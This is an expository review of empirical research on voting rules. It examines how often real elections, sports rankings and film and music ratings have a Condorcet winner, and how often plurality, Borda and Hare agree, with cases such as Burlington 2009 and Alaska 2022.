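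The American Psychological Association's 2007 presidential election, with 13,318 voters and five candidates, was close. James Bray had the most first-place votes and beat every rival head to head, the nearest by 51% to 49%. Under Borda, that rival wins by 39,518 points to 39,424. The rival appeared on 204 more ballots than Bray, which helps under this version of Borda because unlisted candidates get no points.

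Voting rules can also disagree without a near-tie. In the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, the Republican Kurt Wright had 2,953 first-place votes, the Progressive Bob Kiss 2,586 and the Democrat Andy Montroll 2,063. Hare eliminated Montroll and elected Kiss. But Montroll beat Kiss head to head by 54% to 46% and Wright by 56% to 44%, and had 12% more Borda points than either. Plurality, Hare and Borda therefore elect three different people. Chamberlin, Cohen and Merrill found the same squeeze on a central candidate in their spatial models.

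### Races, charts and city rankings

In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar assembled 7,582 elections in 25 datasets, mostly from sport, music charts and published rankings. They analysed twelve of the datasets in detail. These are some of them, with average sizes before any processing:

| Dataset | One "voter" is | Elections | Voters | Candidates |
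|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula 1 season | a race | 71 | 15 | 44 |
| Tour de France | a stage | 97 | 21 | 176 |
| Tennis | a week's world ranking | 29 | 50 | 140 |
| College football week | a media outlet's ranking | 415 | 83 | 220 |
| Spotify day | a country's chart | 362 | 53 | 248 |
| Universities | a ranking criterion | 4 | 19 | 833 |
| Cities | a quality-of-life indicator | 1 | 12 | 216 |

Many of these rankings are incomplete, because a song can be in one country's top 200 and missing from another's. Boehmer and Schaar deleted candidates and voters until every remaining voter had ranked every remaining candidate, using a heuristic to keep the election as large as possible. This avoids inventing preferences, but it favours candidates that appear in every ranking. The Spotify day elections shrank to 21 songs on average, presumably international hits.

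They then generated 500 elections from each dataset. To generate each one, they picked a trimmed election at random, chose 15 of its candidates and drew 30 of its ballots with replacement. So all 500 city elections reuse the same twelve indicators, and this one source has as much weight in the overall averages as hundreds of football rankings.

Overall, 86% of the elections had a Condorcet winner. The figure was about 96% in datasets where the ballots are nearly alike, such as tennis and football, but only 37% for cities. The city indicators often conflict, since big cities tend to have both good health care and polluted air. Even so, 37% is well above the roughly 21% that a normal approximation gives for IC with 15 candidates and 30 voters. In another 28% of the city elections, some candidate lost no contest but tied at least one.

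Hare elected the Condorcet winner 94% of the time, plurality with a runoff 93%, and plurality and Borda 88% each. On the city rankings, the rate was 60% for Hare and 46% for plurality. Borda did worst on the Formula 1 data, at 77%. Boehmer and Schaar found it slightly surprising that Borda did no better than plurality even though it uses much more of the ballot.

One possible reason, illustrated by motor racing, is that a few very bad races can lose a driver the Borda win without changing any head-to-head result. With 15 drivers, Borda gives 14 points for a win and none for last place. Suppose one driver wins 16 of 30 races and comes last in the other 14, while another comes second in those 16 and wins the other 14. The first driver is the Condorcet and plurality winner but has 224 Borda points against the second driver's 404.

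Borda and plurality chose the same winner in 74% of elections, the lowest rate of any pair, while Hare and plurality with a runoff did so in 96%, the highest. When there was no Condorcet winner, Hare and the runoff still agreed 82% of the time, but agreement between every other pair fell by 27 to 48 percentage points. In these elections, Borda and Copeland formed one group and the three rules that rely on first-place votes formed another.

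Boehmer and Schaar conclude that the high agreement reported in earlier studies seems to occur only when there is a Condorcet winner, many voters per candidate, or both. A Condorcet winner raises agreement because most rules usually elect that candidate. But only 14% of their elections lacked one, so excluding those would raise agreement between any of these pairs by four to eight points, and Borda and plurality would still disagree about a fifth of the time.

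The number of voters per candidate could explain much of the rest. With 30 voters and 15 candidates, each candidate gets only two first places on average, so chance affects the results of plurality and Hare even more than in Peek's elections. But Boehmer and Schaar never varied these numbers. They based this half of their conclusion on a comparison with earlier studies, which had fewer candidates and many more voters but also different kinds of ballots.

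### Larger collections of votes

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, provide a better test of the effect of electorate size on Condorcet winners. They counted them in four collections:

| Collection | Elections | Average candidates | Average voters | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 73.6% |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 98.7% |
| Australia | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 100% |
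| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 99.6% |

(The averages for the polls cover only those with a Condorcet winner.)

Internet polls differ from political elections in more than size, but the pattern also holds among the polls. According to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*, Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, found a Condorcet winner in 83% of non-political polls with at least 10 votes and in 98.8% of those with at least 300. Fewer ties can't fully explain the increase, because under IC with nine candidates the rate would level off at about 55% even once ties were negligible. Myers's figures look much more like samples from populations that already have a majority favourite.

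In each of the two American elections without a Condorcet winner, one head-to-head contest was very close. In a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, the three margins were 557, 299 and 46. If eight voters in Minneapolis, or 24 in Oakland, had reversed their preference in the closest contest, there would have been a Condorcet winner.

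Several recent studies also compare the winners under different rules. The largest is the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, which covers about 4,000 elections from 2024–25 research, roughly half of them political. It reports that Hare and Condorcet methods "agree an overwhelming amount of the time", though its summary gives no percentage, and concludes that the choice between them makes little practical difference.

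A smaller study, *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation on Ranked-Choice Electoral Outcomes* (2023), examined 1,171 elections, of which 13 had no Condorcet winner. Hare failed to elect the Condorcet winner in 52 elections regardless of how many candidates voters could rank, and in seven more when they could rank the most. With the longest ballots, it therefore failed in 59 of the 1,158 elections that had a Condorcet winner. This gives an efficiency of 94.9%, a few points below the Temple figure.

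Only 132 of those elections were for a single seat, which may account for the difference. When several seats are open, a party often nominates several candidates, and its supporters may rank them in different orders. *Studying RCV methods with real election data*, Wellesley College's data site for the 4,000-election study, lists eight ways to reduce each party in Scotland's multi-seat elections to one candidate before comparing rules.

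### Film and music ratings

Ratings websites have far more data than election offices. In *An Empirical Study of Voting Rules and Manipulation with Large Datasets*, Mattei, Forshee and Goldsmith used 100 million Netflix ratings of 17,770 films. They treated each set of three films as an election and counted a user as a voter only if the user had given each film a different rating. They kept sets with at least 350 such voters, which left 14.0 million elections. Adding a fourth film produced another 11.4 million.

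Plurality, Borda and Hare each elected the Condorcet winner about 95% of the time. With three films, giving one point to each of a voter's top two is the same as antiplurality, and it elected the Condorcet winner only 88% of the time. Mattei and colleagues also compared each rule's full ranking with Copeland's. The average rank correlation was about 0.98 for Borda and for a version of Hare that produces a full ranking. For plurality, it was 0.92 with three films and 0.87 with four.

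Cycles were very rare. Brandt and colleagues counted 54,650 four-film elections without a Condorcet winner. At most about 22,000 four-film elections had a cycle that prevented one, so ties must account for most of the 54,650. Single-peaked preferences can't explain why cycles were so rare, because fewer than one in 2,000 of the three-film elections were single-peaked.

Mattei and colleagues acknowledge that the way they selected voters may explain part of this result. They kept only voters who had given every film in an election a different rating. Netflix ratings ran from one to five stars, so a voter in a four-film election needed four different ratings out of a possible five. The remaining voters had unusually clear opinions, and elections among people who hesitate between the films might well be closer.

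Hansen, in *The Random Pairs Voting Rule*, kept such people in. Hansen took Yahoo users' ratings of musical artists, on a scale from 0 to 100, and formed 61,566 elections with seven artists and at least 60,000 voters each. All but 70 had a Condorcet winner. The efficiencies, in percent, were much lower than for Netflix:

| Rule | Yahoo, all elections | Yahoo, 80,000 voters or more | Merrill, IC |
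|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 60.6 | 60.0 | 52.0 |
| Top two get a point each | 71.2 | 67.6 | 63.7 |
| Borda | 81.5 | 77.7 | 85.3 |
| Highest total rating | 77.4 | 81.0 | – |

These elections meet both of Boehmer and Schaar's conditions, with a Condorcet winner 99.9% of the time and more than 8,500 voters per candidate. Plurality still failed to elect two in five of the Condorcet winners, so the conditions are not sufficient for high agreement, though they may be necessary.

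The match with Merrill's IC results is probably a coincidence, although Hansen calls it striking. Of Merrill's seven-candidate IC elections, 35.7% had no Condorcet winner, compared with 0.11% here.

Tied ratings are a more likely cause of the low efficiencies. In the full data, nearly 30% of ratings were 0, about 24% were 90 and about 12% were 100. Hansen first broke ties by the artists' identification numbers, and the artist with the lowest number nearly always won under plurality. Hansen then broke them at random, so a user with four tied favourites gave each a quarter of a first-place vote on average. The head-to-head counts ignored ties, so the plurality and Condorcet winners came from different versions of the same ballots.

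The number of elections also overstates the evidence, because the same few popular artists may appear in many of them. Hansen drew the artists from the 500 with the most ratings and kept only sets in which at least 60,000 users had rated every artist. Just 20 artists can form 77,520 sets of seven. Netflix and Yahoo users were also not choosing a winner. They had a reason to rate honestly, since accurate ratings brought better recommendations, but they rated only what they had chosen to watch or hear.

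### Names left off the ballot

In 430 of the Temple elections, 41.8% of voters ranked only one candidate and 26.4% filled in the whole ballot. Some voters could not rank every candidate. Fox and Bruyns note that Minneapolis, for example, allows only three names however many candidates are standing. Single-name ballots may explain some of the agreement between rules in political elections.

Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022 shows what can depend on it. These are the ballots, without write-ins, as Fox and Bruyns give them:

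| First choice | No second choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | 11,181 | – | 27,165 | 15,488 |
| Palin | 21,177 | 34,155 | – | 3,678 |
| Peltola | 23,650 | 47,407 | 4,699 | – |

Mary Peltola wins under plurality and Hare. Nick Begich has the fewest first places but beats Sarah Palin easily and Peltola by 87,989 to 79,434, so he is the Condorcet winner. The Begich-Peltola count leaves out the 21,177 people who listed only Palin. If they had the same second choices as Palin's other voters, 90% would prefer Begich, and his lead would grow from about 8,600 votes to 25,600. If more than 70% of them preferred Peltola, she would beat Begich.

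McCune and Wilson use a proportional method of this kind to complete single-name ballots, then analyse the elections with and without the additions. More than 99% of their real elections have a Condorcet winner. Completing the ballots makes them easier to compare with simulated ones, but it assumes that voters who list only one name would rank the other candidates the way voters who list more do. Some voters who list only one name may have no second preference.

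Borda is especially sensitive to short ballots. McCune and McCune compared seven methods on more than 200 American elections and found that the choice of method matters less often than much of the theory suggests. Fox and Bruyns report that the lowest agreement rate in that study was about 76%, between plurality and one of two versions of Borda. Calia and colleagues found 91.4% agreement between plurality and Borda in political elections. The two studies used different elections and may also have scored short ballots differently.

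### Votes cast for another rule

Recorded ballots also reflect the voting rule in force. Researchers find the plurality winner of a Hare election by counting first places, but some voters would have chosen differently if they could name only one candidate, and different candidates might have stood under plurality.

Even under Hare, voters may not rank candidates sincerely. In Alaska, Begich would have won if 2,589 of the voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second had swapped the two, because Hare would then have eliminated Palin. Too few did so to change the result, but the ballots don't show how many of the voters who ranked Begich first actually preferred Palin.

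The baseball awards raise a similar doubt. All the methods agreed in 72 of the 77 votes, which Calia and colleagues attribute mainly to the fact that each writer's ballot is published. One exception was the American League's 2016 award for best pitcher. Justin Verlander had six more first-place votes than Rick Porcello, but Porcello won on points and also beat Verlander head to head, 16 to 14. Two writers left Verlander off their five-name ballots. Calia and colleagues suspect strategic voting but found no other evidence of it.

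Surveys can avoid some of this, because rating a party doesn't help to elect it. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, with about 1,730 respondents per election, and turned like–dislike ratings into rankings. They found a majority cycle that prevented a Condorcet winner in one of the 41 presidential elections (Peru, 2011) and none of the 212 parliamentary elections. The cycle in Peru disappeared when they weighted respondents to correct for under-represented groups.

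Barbaro and Kurella put any party that a respondent hadn't rated at the bottom of that respondent's ranking, but using the party's median rating instead gave almost the same frequency of cycles. They also resampled each survey 10,000 times, and in 198 of the parliamentary elections no resample had a cycle. The ratings come from post-election surveys, though, and the study treats each country as a single district. The study is strong evidence that cycles among national parties are rare, but it didn't test how often plurality, Borda and Hare would have chosen the same winner.
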